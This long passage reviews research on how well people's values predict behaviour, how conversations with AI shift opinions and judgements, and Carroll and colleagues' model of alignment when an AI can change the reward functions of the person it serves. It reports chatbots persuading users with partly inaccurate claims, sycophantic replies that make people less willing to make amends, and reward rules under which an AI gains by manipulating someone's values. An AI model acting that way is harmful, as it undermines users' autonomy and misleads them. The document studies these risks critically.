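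*Take Time to Be a Good Samaritan*, by Lyons-Padilla, reports that about 10% of the students who believed they were late stopped to help, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. Having the parable in mind made no significant difference. Darley and Batson also measured whether each student treated religion as a means to other things, as an end in itself or as a search for meaning. This did not predict who stopped, but among those who did, it was related to the kind of help they gave.

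The experiment is striking but small. Darley and Batson analysed 40 students, most of them in the middle group, so each of the two percentages comes from about ten people or fewer. They also measured types of religiosity, not how much the students cared about helping. As future ministers, the students may all have cared about it a good deal, and if they cared equally, that value could not predict which of them would help.

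The hurried students did not necessarily act against their values either. Lyons-Padilla suggests that people who are short of time have to choose between helping and their other goals, while people with time to spare notice more of what is around them. A student who hurried past may have acted on a different value, thinking it wrong to keep the assistant waiting, or may have hardly noticed the man, so that his concern for others was never prompted.

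In *The Person and the Situation* (1991), the psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett put a ceiling of about .3 on the correlation between a measured trait and what a person does in a new situation. Darley and Batson mention a 1928 finding that people who were honest in one situation were not especially likely to be honest in the next. Writers on the subject also used to cite the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. It lost its standing as evidence because recordings and archives revealed that the staff had coached the guards to be tough.

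Even with a ceiling of .3 for traits, situations leave some of the remaining variation in behaviour unexplained. In 1983 the psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous situational experiments, including the one at the seminary, into correlations. These were around .4, which corresponds to 16% of the variation. An assistant told only that a student was late would predict his behaviour somewhat better than one told only his values, but it would still often be wrong.

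### Many occasions instead of one

The main reply to the situationists is that one act is a bad measure of anything, just as one exam question is a bad measure of a student's knowledge. A hurried morning or a bad night's sleep can decide what someone does once, but over many occasions such influences tend to cancel out. If a value correlates at r with each of n acts, and the acts correlate with one another at c on average, the value's correlation with the average of all the acts is

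R = r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

If a value correlates .2 with a single act (r) and the acts correlate .15 with each other (c), the value correlates .41 with the average of ten acts and .50 with the average of a hundred. The correlation can't exceed r/√c, about .52 here, however many acts are averaged, so averaging won't produce a strong correlation if the value has little to do with how the person usually behaves.

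In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (2019), Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues asked 703 Poles how often in the past year they had done each of 209 everyday things, such as ironing or gambling. Most single acts correlated only weakly with any of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined list. When they combined the ten acts most closely related to each value, the correlations between these combined measures and the values ranged from .25 to .45, with an average of .32.

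These figures overstate the link between values and behaviour, because Skimina and colleagues picked the ten acts most strongly correlated with each value and then tested them on the same data. Even if 209 acts were unrelated to a value and to one another, picking the best ten in a sample of this size would produce a combined correlation of nearly .3. Real acts correlate with one another, so chance would produce less than that, but the lower figures still deserve little weight. The .45 for tradition is more convincing, because several of the acts behind it, such as saying a blessing at meals, individually correlated with tradition at more than .3.

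Averaging also fits a more sensible idea of what it means to have a value. Skimina and colleagues distinguish what matters to a person in general from what matters to her at a particular moment. Someone who values benevolence responds more readily than other people when somebody needs help, even though she isn't kind on every occasion. So a weak link between values and single acts doesn't show that values are only an observer's description.

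### Values that people care about most

The link between a value and behaviour may be stronger the more important the value is to a person. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, used quantile correlations and found this pattern even for behaviour that circumstances limit heavily, such as the share of their spending that people devote to clothes and shoes.

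In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024) compared Australians' values with their behaviour one and two years later and found that the pattern also holds over time. In their later study of stability, tradition correlated with traditional behaviour a year later at .63 at the 90th percentile of importance and at .22 at the 10th. After two years the correlations were .66 and .20. An assistant could therefore plan a devout user's year around religious festivals with some confidence. It would learn much less from knowing that another user cared little for tradition, since that person might still go to church to please a parent.

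Tradition, however, is among the values most closely related to behaviour. Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found in *Values and Behavior* that tradition and stimulation were strongly related to the behaviour that expresses them, but that benevolence, security, conformity and achievement were only marginally related to theirs. A person's questionnaire answers may therefore be a poor guide to how kindly they behave. One likely reason is that most people look after their families and keep their promises whether or not they rate benevolence highly, because others expect it of them. Such behaviour is then easy to predict, but knowing a person's values adds little to the prediction.

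### Saying and doing

Most of these studies relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, which can make values seem to affect behaviour more than they do. A man who thinks of himself as generous may say both that generosity matters to him and that he often helps others. The correlation then links two parts of his self-image. The risk is greatest with vague questions, so van den Berg and colleagues asked about specific conduct, such as the number of days on which people had eaten chicken. In their first and third studies, they also asked about values and behaviour in separate surveys, which gave people less opportunity to make their answers match. Forgetting has the opposite effect, because random errors in recall weaken a correlation.

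Experimenters can avoid the problem by giving people something to decide. In *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* (Nezlek, 2024), 1,655 students made nine choices about how to divide points between themselves and a stranger. For example, they could choose 500 points each, or 550 for themselves and 300 for the stranger. Students who tended to take the stranger's interests into account placed more importance on benevolence, universalism and conformity than the others did, and less on power, achievement and pleasure. But the stranger was imaginary, so being generous required no real sacrifice. Nezlek also left out students who did not make at least six choices of the same type, and these may be the people whose values predict their behaviour least well.

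Nezlek describes smaller experiments that come closer to showing cause and effect. In one, 81 students played a game in which they could contribute to a charity. The researchers varied how prominent values were in the students' minds and concluded that the students' values had influenced how they played. In another, with 257 students, the link between values and how much people gave away was stronger after a reminder of their values or of themselves.

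Sagiv and Roccas (2021), in *How Do Values Affect Behavior?*, group the ways values lead to action under accessibility, interpretation and control. The experiments with reminders bear on accessibility, or how readily a value comes to mind. A writing exercise may have a similar effect. In a study described in Karlstad University's *Imagine the future helps us live more in line with our values* (2026), about a thousand people imagined a day in their future. Those who imagined a distant day went on to live more in line with their values than those who imagined a day a few weeks away. Reminders have limits, though. Yang (2025), reviewing earlier research in *The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values*, notes that lack of time, lack of money and institutional rules can all keep people from acting on their values.

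### How much prediction control needs

On this evidence, control of AI cannot depend on a system predicting each thing a person does from a list of that person's values. Inferring a value from a single act is just as unreliable, because a correlation of .3 between a value and an act is equally weak in both directions. A system that watched one seminary student walk past the man in the doorway would have almost no grounds for concluding that he did not care about others. It would do better to collect many acts from varied circumstances and record those circumstances, such as whether he was late.

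But an assistant doesn't always need to predict single acts, and sometimes it should not try to reproduce them. Even if it could foresee perfectly that the student would hurry past, he might still prefer an assistant that told him the recording could wait. When people fall short of values they endorse, an assistant that knows those values may help them more than one that copies their behaviour. It would still need to know whether the student had fallen short of his values or had decided that keeping his appointment mattered more.

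Long-run patterns are enough to guide arrangements that last months or years. The woman with the adopted child may work late on any given Tuesday, but if she puts her child first over a year, an assistant can sensibly keep most of her evenings free and let her make exceptions. Correlations of .4 or .5 justify a starting guess that she can easily correct, but not selling her house or turning down the post abroad without asking her.

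Control in the minimal sense, in which a system avoids what people would object to, needs even less. Correlations between values and behaviour are weak evidence about whether this is possible, because they measure differences between people. Almost everyone avoids walking into fires, so how much people value their own safety hardly correlates with whether they avoid them, but their behaviour is easy to predict. Where people object to different things, a system needs more specific knowledge. Knowing that a user cares about fairness in general will hardly help an assistant predict whether she would mind it ordering chicken, but knowing her opinions about animals might.

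Objecting is an act too, and it can fail at the same four stages as any other. A user may not notice what the assistant has done or see what is wrong with it. She may be reluctant to argue with a system her employer paid for, or unable to find the button that stops it. Russell's deferential machine yields when a person objects, but a person in a hurry may approve a plan she would have rejected if she had had ten minutes to consider it. Designers who rely on objections therefore have to give people time to object, and a system should not treat a busy user's silence as good evidence that she agrees.

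## How far values can be moved by other people and by AI

A busy user may stay silent because she had no time to object or because the assistant has won her over. If an assistant can change what she cares about, her approval is poor evidence that it serves her values. A person's values change only if something she treats as important in general, such as fairness or the welfare of her neighbours, comes to matter more or less to her. If the assistant talks the woman with the adopted child into supporting a new airport near her town, it has changed her opinion about one policy. If it persuades her that a colleague who hired his nephew did nothing wrong, it has changed her judgement of one case. Her values may be the same as before. For example, if she learns that the airport would bring two thousand jobs, she may support it out of the same concern for her neighbours that once made her oppose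 it.

### Deliberate attempts to change values

Bardi and Goodwin proposed that values change by two routes, as Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) explain in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*. On the automatic route, something in the surroundings, such as a song, brings a value to mind and affects how the person sees what comes next. The effect usually wears off unless the cue keeps returning. On the effortful route, the person consciously reconsiders what matters, perhaps after moving to another city. Reminders work mainly by the automatic route, while arguments and the wish to be consistent work mainly by the effortful one. Identifying with an admired person and adapting to a new group can work by both.

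Rokeach's method of self-confrontation relies on people's wish to be consistent. People rank their values and then learn something unwelcome about their ranking. Rokeach told students that their peers ranked freedom far above equality, and suggested that students who did so cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. A student who had given the same ranking but thought of herself as fair could remove the discomfort by moving equality up. In a later version, Gregory Maio and colleagues showed British students an invented ranking attributed to their peers, and had them write about why their peers prized the top value. That value became more important to the students, and the values opposite it on Schwartz's circle became less important.

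Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 similar experiments published between 1998 and 2019. More than half tried only to increase concern for other people and nature. Researchers had participants think about their own death, remember being comforted by a parent, or watch scenes from the film *Into the Wild*. In several experiments, they simply asked participants to give reasons for their values. Many people have never had to defend widely shared values such as equality, so they may have few arguments ready when someone attacks those values. Students who rehearsed arguments about equality before reading an essay against it rated equality about 0.57 standard deviations higher than students who had not.

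Most of the effects were small to medium, which by convention means roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. They may be overestimates, since journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Most participants were students, and they could often guess which answer the researchers hoped for. Only two of the 25 experiments checked whether the change lasted for weeks. In one, participants imagined how good it would feel to live up to each of their values. Three months later, only protecting the environment, social justice and social order were still more important to them than before.

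The other came from *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014), which tested a half-hour programme on 142 undergraduates in three experiments. Students read evidence that people are kinder than most of us think, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one occasion in detail, and wrote an essay to convince others that kindness matters. A comparison group did similar exercises about personality. According to Russo and colleagues, the programme raised the importance of concern for others by 0.53 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.43 after four weeks. Students also became more likely to behave helpfully (0.64), which is some evidence that they weren't just giving the expected answers. But the four-week figure comes from 58 students, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

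### Defending an answer one never gave

People may also fail to notice when someone else changes their answer. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which 160 people in a park rated how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, from 1 to 9. Some statements were general principles and others were about current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime. When participants turned the page, a strip of paper stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions of some statements, for example with "permitted" instead of "forbidden", while the ratings stayed the same. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

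Participants caught fewer than half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong, and 69% missed at least one. Many argued fluently for the view they had just rejected. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals than others. Participants missed 31% of the reversals even when their original answer was at either end of the scale (1 or 9).

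This effect, known as choice blindness, is a problem for anyone who treats a person's stated reasons as a reliable guide to their values. But it is weaker evidence that people have no values to report. Most people would trust a mark in their own handwriting over their memory of a survey. The question about e-mail also sets privacy against safety, and someone who cares about both can sincerely argue either side. People noticed the switch more often when they had agreed or disagreed strongly. Hall and colleagues did not check later whether anyone kept the new view. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people in other experiments of this type came to like the swapped option more, but those measurements were taken seconds after the choice.

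AI writing assistants create a similar situation every day, because they put words under people's names that those people did not write. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and an AI model turned each view into a paragraph. The researchers told participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly. Many of the paragraphs may already have been accurate, so this doesn't show that anyone's opinion moved.

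### Opinions

Strong evidence shows that conversations with AI can change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a particular side. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

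In the experiment with a follow-up, 36 to 42% of the effect remained a month later. That is a lot for a nine-minute conversation, although few people may choose to argue with an AI about taxation outside a paid study.

The way the models persuaded people suggests that people's values mostly did not change. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to use moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, worked worse than just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Under the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% were inaccurate. So a typical participant may have kept the same concerns but acquired new beliefs, some of them false, about which policy would serve those concerns. This is an inference, because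 Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure values.

AI help with writing can also influence people's views. In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant set up to suggest text for one side. Both their text and the opinions they reported afterwards leaned towards the assistant's side. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) examined how this happens, using 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. People spent much of their time reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, and less thinking of ideas. They felt in full control because they could edit anything, and did not notice the influence.

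### Judgements of particular cases

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an experiment that measured less than the title suggests. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral eight actions were, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating each of four actions, participants spent five minutes discussing it with a chatbot that tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones. After rating each of the other four, they chatted about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

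When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with 26 of the participants who returned, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other four actions hardly changed. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets.

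Some of this movement could have happened without persuasion. Unusually high and low answers tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this explanation. The follow-up asked about the same eight actions, so participants may have remembered and repeated their latest answers. Even a lasting change would be a change in how participants judge specific actions, such as a teacher using a ruler on a sleepy pupil. A participant could come to judge the teacher less harshly while caring as much as before about children and about discipline.

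A chatbot can also affect how people judge themselves by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Half of them talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which readily endorsed what they had done. On seven-point scales, these people rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the gap may come partly from the other chatbot making people more contrite. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, so after eight rounds of reassurance, someone who cares about being fair to a friend may not notice that fairness is at stake.

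### General priorities and new wants

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, did measure values. They asked 200 American adults for written advice on three dilemmas, one after another. In one, which was close to the woman's, someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live. After each dilemma, participants completed a short form of Schwartz's questionnaire. Before advising on the second, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text that set out the considerations.

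People who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal concerns and away from social ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the readers. Most of the shift came from placing more importance on success and power, and they did not report caring much less about other people. The shift is almost as large as the immediate effect of Arieli and colleagues' half-hour programme, although nobody was trying to produce it. But it had almost disappeared after the next dilemma, which took about six minutes and involved no AI.

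This fits the automatic route, but it is less clear that AI was the cause, because the conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading and no group spent the extra time thinking alone or talking to a person. The experiment does show that answers to a values questionnaire can depend on what someone was doing five minutes earlier.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the best study so far of whether regular use has more lasting effects. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions that differed in warmth, and randomly assigned each person to one. At the end, people who had talked to the warmer versions were more inclined than those who had talked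 to the colder ones to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100. They also believed more strongly that AI systems are conscious, by 4.9 points. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, neither effect was detectable a month later.

The warm versions also became less engaging over the month, while people grew sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. These are changes in what people want and what they believe about consciousness, not in their basic values. The comparison between the groups also can't show that repetition made the effects accumulate, because the daily users had talked to the model that same week, whereas the others had had a month to forget it. But people who use an assistant every day don't get a month-long break.

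### Influence in ordinary use

In experiments, researchers choose the topic and tell the model what to do. For *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead used software to classify 1.5 million conversations between Claude and its users. Among other things, they looked for the potential for "value judgment distortion", which arises when a user hands moral judgements over to the AI. In some conversations, the model declared a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to the user.

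Even the most common severe problem measured, a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where values matter most. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than usual. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could reflect a change in who sends feedback.

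These figures describe what happened in the conversations, and Sharma and colleagues could seldom see what users did or valued afterwards. They did find people who had sent AI-drafted messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their regret suggests that their own values had persisted. People whose values had shifted to match the AI's advice would not complain, so they would be much harder to find in the data.

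### Whether values resist influence or the studies are too short

This evidence may mean that people's values resist most influence. New facts change people's opinions, and arguments about a case change their moral verdicts, but their general priorities return to where they were within minutes unless they work hard at changing them. That would fit the panel studies, in which most adults' values drifted only slowly. Alternatively, the experiments run so far may have been unable to detect the effects of constant exposure.

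| Study | What people reported | Time with the AI | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions on policies | About 9 minutes | One month later |
| Teng and colleagues | Judgements of particular actions | 5 minutes for each action | About two weeks later |
| Cheng and colleagues | Judgement of their own quarrel | Eight rounds of chat | Straight afterwards |
| Rahman and colleagues | General value priorities | Up to 10 minutes | After the next task |
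| Kirk and colleagues | Wish for AI companionship, beliefs about AI | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | End of the four weeks |

The only experiment in this section that measured basic values lasted about half an hour, so neither it nor the month-long experiment shows whether chatbots change those values over longer periods. The long Dutch panel studies don't show this either, because their surveys ended by 2020, before chatbots came into wide use.

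Studies like these could easily miss a slow effect. Suppose daily use of an assistant raised the importance people place on achievement by a fiftieth of a standard deviation a month. In the Dutch panel, concern for all people and nature took a year to rise by about that much. After five years, the assistant's effect would total 1.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past almost nine-tenths of the population. Yet an experiment that compared two groups once would need about 39,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect after one month. After a year, it would need about 270 in each. Researchers would therefore learn much more from following a few hundred people for a year than from recruiting another large group for an afternoon.

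This calculation assumes that small pushes add up, and they may not. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found almost entirely disappeared, leaving little for later shifts to build on. People also hear from friends, employers and advertisers, who push them in different directions. The influence of AI assistants may be less likely to cancel out, though, because millions of people use the same few assistants. The three chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment moved people's priorities in nearly the same direction, even though they came from competing companies.

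Some evidence suggests that long exposure matters. The largest changes in Russo and colleagues' review came from an experiment in which four people lived in a sealed habitat for 180 days. Their care for people close to them rose by about two standard deviations, and their concern for people in general and nature fell by almost as much. This proves little, because the experiment was so small and had no comparison group. But the migrants from Russia to Finland also changed their priorities when their whole surroundings changed. Consulting an AI assistant all day is more like living in new surroundings than hearing a single argument.

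Even a shift that always fades could matter if the assistant is present whenever its user makes a decision. Suppose the woman discusses the post abroad with it, and for ten minutes success matters slightly more to her than usual, so she accepts. By dinner her priorities are back to normal, and a questionnaire the next morning would show no change. But she still has a contract, and a year in another country may change her values in ways the conversation did not.

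So it is reasonable to think that people's values resist change in a single conversation, but this has not been tested over years of daily use. The evidence is also limited to the models tested so far. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments ended in May 2025, estimated that a tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model would add about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, while a change in how developers trained the same model could add more than twice that. A better test would randomly assign people to assistants with different characters for a year, and give them Schwartz's questionnaire before, during and some weeks after. It would have to compare assistants with one another, because it is becoming hard to find people who use none. Until then, an assistant trying to learn what its user values should not rely on what she says at the end of a long conversation with it. It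 would do better to ask her on another day, before they have discussed anything.

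## What AI alignment methods do when the values they aim at move

An assistant may get a clearer answer by asking a user what matters to her on a quiet day, but it still has to decide how to act when that answer differs from last year's. Engineers often settle this without noticing when they give the system one reward function to maximise. The details of training then determine whether that function reflects what people valued before, during or after their use of the system.

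### A person whose reward function can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model that makes this choice explicit. Russell, who proposed the deferential machines, is a co-author.

In the standard model of a system that acts step by step, each action changes the situation, and a single reward function scores the change. Carroll and colleagues replace that function with a separate one for each state of mind the person could be in. A state of mind includes whatever affects how the person would judge the system's conduct, such as values, beliefs and moods. Each action can change the person's state of mind as well as the situation.

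The symbol s stands for a situation, a for an action and θ (theta) for a state of mind. A person in state of mind θ gives the score R_θ(s, a, s′) to action a when it turns situation s into s′. A transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability that the action leads to situation s′ and state of mind θ′. If that probability depends on the action, the AI can influence the person.

The model doesn't specify which of a person's states of mind should be used to judge each action. The choice doesn't matter if one plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have, and Carroll and colleagues call all other cases normatively ambiguous. In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or leave him alone. Before he believes the theories, Bob wants never to see them, even if he becomes a believer, but as a believer he wants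 always to see them, even if he stops believing.

### Ten Saturdays

Which of two plans is better can depend on whether an AI judges them by a person's old values or new ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. An assistant plans a man's Saturdays for ten weeks. It can arrange the hill walks he enjoys now, which earn 1 point a week. Or it can spend the first Saturday, for no points, getting him interested in a mobile game, and let him play on the other nine. Each Saturday of play is worth 3 points by his new values but none by his old ones.

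| How the assistant counts | Walks | Persuasion, then the game |
|---|---|---|
| By the values he holds each week | 10 | 27 |
| By the values he held at the start | 10 | 0 |
| By the first week alone | 1 | 0 |

Persuasion scores 27 points and the walks score 10 if the assistant goes by the values he holds each week, but persuasion scores 0 and the walks still score 10 if it goes by his initial values. An assistant that looks only one week ahead also chooses the walks, because persuasion scores one point less in that week. If it looked two weeks ahead, it would persuade him, since persuasion would score 3 points and the walks 2.

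A compromise between his initial and new values would not necessarily protect him. If the assistant weighted them equally, persuasion would still score highest, at 13.5. His initial values would need about 63% of the weight to prevent this.

These sums also assume that a point means the same before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues show how this can go badly wrong. Suppose a person gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After being influenced, the person scores everything higher, giving 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Both before and after, the person would rather be left alone. But an AI that adds up the scores will influence the person at every step except the last, because the 20 points for influencing the changed person are more than the 5 for leaving the original person alone.

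### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which judgements count.

| Notion | What the AI aims for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | High scores at each step by the values the person holds at that step | It rewards making people easier to satisfy. |
| Final reward | High scores for the whole period by the values the person ends up with | It ignores earlier objections to the change. |
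| Initial reward | High scores for the whole period by the values the person started with | It can lock those values in or make the later person miserable. |
| Natural shifts reward | High scores by the values the person would have had at each step without the AI | It gives no credit for helping values improve, and can still cause unwanted influence. |
| Constrained real-time reward | High real-time scores, but only by plans that leave the development of the person's values unchanged | It often permits only inaction. |
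| Myopic reward | A high score at the next step | It overlooks later harm and makes the AI less capable. |
| Privileged reward | High scores by one set of values that designers consider correct | Designers may choose wrongly, and the AI may still move the person away from those values. |
| ParetoUD | A plan that is no worse than inaction by any values the person could come to have | It often permits only inaction. |

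Bob's case shows what is wrong with real-time reward. The AI earns 10 points for each step it leaves him alone. It loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory, but that theory converts him, and he then gives 100 points for each later one. Over three steps, the AI earns 100 points by converting him and 30 by leaving him alone. Final reward constrains the AI even less, because the converted Bob also approves of the step that converted him.

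Initial reward looks safer because the AI can't change the scores it follows by influencing Bob. But if Bob is already a believer when engineers learn his values, the AI will keep him a believer and pull him back if he starts to doubt. Retraining the AI every year may not help, because each year Bob will ask to stay as he is.

Initial reward can even lead an AI to change the values of the person it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy, but he won't start without encouragement. An AI that goes by his initial values talks him into it. He comes to hate the life, but the AI keeps him writing. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because he would have kept his ambition if the AI had left him alone.

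An AI under constrained real-time reward would leave both men alone, but it also could not help people who want to change. A therapy chatbot would be useless if it could not change the course of its users' state of mind.

ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) permits influence that every possible version of the person would welcome. It also rules out a plan if another acceptable plan is better by some of the person's possible values and worse by none. It works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook, Taylor the teacher and Taylor as she is now all agree that staying stuck would be worst, so the AI may encourage either career. In Bob's case, however, it permits only inaction. Kanwal and Tran expect this to happen often in real life.

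Comparing plans with inaction can also make ParetoUD too permissive. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 for the man with the free Saturdays, whichever values are used. The game is no worse than doing nothing by his old values and much better by his new ones, so the rule allows the persuasion. The walks would have been better by his old values but not by his new ones, so the rule does not require them.

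Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either invites unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their evidence is a set of small examples, which show that a rule can fail but not how often it would. A designer who knows the setting might find a rule that works there, but finding one for a general-purpose assistant is much harder.

Another of their examples shows why. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to bother her. If it nudges her into exercising, she will be glad, and will want such nudges in future even when she is tired. The numbers in her case are the same as in Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. A rule that uses only the numbers cannot nudge Diana without also converting Bob.

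The scores leave out how the change comes about, which matters greatly for whether it is legitimate. They also leave out what people think of the change itself, as distinct from the life it leads to, although Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to include this. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), for example, 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users. Many of them wanted AI to leave decisions to people, and others worried about bias.

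### Looking further ahead

An AI that plans further ahead has more to gain from changing people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which a person has two possible reward functions and the AI can irreversibly move the person from the first to the second. Suppose the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than it could without it. If it maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead, it will always make the change, because the extra reward from later steps will outweigh any reward lost in persuading the person.

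In the Saturday example, if the assistant looks H weeks ahead and persuasion takes k weeks, the game earns 3(H − k) points and the walks earn H. Persuasion earns more when H is greater than 1.5k, so an assistant that needed four weeks to persuade the man would do it if it looked at least seven weeks ahead. Longer training episodes also let a system discover forms of influence that take too many steps to learn from short ones.

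But planning less far ahead is not always safer. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the site its readers' trust later. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose that headline, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. YouTube tried systems that plan further ahead partly for this reason. However, a system that plans far enough ahead to account for trust may also learn to build a habit that users cannot break.

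It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. A recommender may choose one video at a time but rank each by the predicted length of the viewer's whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions become accurate enough, it ends up choosing as if it had planned the session in advance.

Under simplifying assumptions, Carroll and colleagues match methods in use to several of the eight notions. Recommenders that learn to maximise total clicks come close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's judgements of finished replies resembles final reward, because a reply may already have flattered or persuaded people by the time they judge it. It also resembles myopic reward if the training optimises each reply without regard to what follows.

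Sharma and colleagues tested how strong this incentive is in a preference model, a program that developers use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. They generated several replies to each message and picked the one the model rated highest. Sometimes that reply could weaken the user's own judgement, for example by settling a moral question for them, even though there was a better one. But the model did not strongly favour such replies. This is mildly reassuring about single replies, but less so about systems that learn from months of conversation, which have time to benefit from influencing the user.

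### Moral change or noise

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI is given a person's reward functions and how they change. A real system has only data on what people say and do, and must infer whether a different answer means that the person's values have changed. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues shows that this is hard even with many answers from each person.

Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. When the same two patients came up again, these 404 sometimes departed from their usual answer, for some pairs about a fifth of the time. The order of the patients and of their features varied so that people could not rely on remembering their answers. The comparisons ranged from easy ones, where seven of the eight features favoured one patient, to hard ones, where each patient was ahead on four.

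Keswani and colleagues also estimated each person's decision rule from each session and checked whether the rules from different sessions would lead to the same choice of patients. The further apart two sessions were, the less their rules matched, but the link was weak (a correlation of −.12). The team then split the participants at the median on the steadiness of their answers and of their rules. Of these participants, 147 were relatively steady in both, 153 were unsteady in both, and 104 were steady in only one.

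This unsteadiness made people's choices harder to predict. When a separate model was trained on each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of only 5 points, but it was less accurate for every group.

Some of the 16 points are unavoidable. If someone gives an unusual answer one time in five, a model that knows their usual answers perfectly will still be wrong one time in five. The trend over time is better evidence that something changed. In three of four tests on the group unsteady in both respects, models trained on one session made more mistakes as the questions went on. Constant noise would have kept the error rate level, though increasing tiredness could have raised it.

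People with steady answers tended to base their choices on fewer features as the study went on. Someone might begin by considering the patients' drinking, work and criminal records, and end by looking only at how many years each would gain. That person may have worked out what mattered, in which case an AI should learn from the last session, or may have become tired, in which case it should learn from the first.

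The available remedies also work against each other. Some training methods give more weight to recent answers, which makes a system quicker to follow a change of mind, while others slow it down by treating surprising answers as errors. Engineers need to know what kind of change they face before they choose a method. Kiley and Vaisey's test for lasting updates could help to distinguish a new rule from temporary wavering, but it could not show whether the new rule came from reflection or fatigue.

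Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. This should help, although the clipboard experiment in the park showed that people can fluently defend answers they never gave. They also suggest telling people when their answers conflict. A participant who sees both answers side by side can at least say which to keep, so the system doesn't have to infer it.

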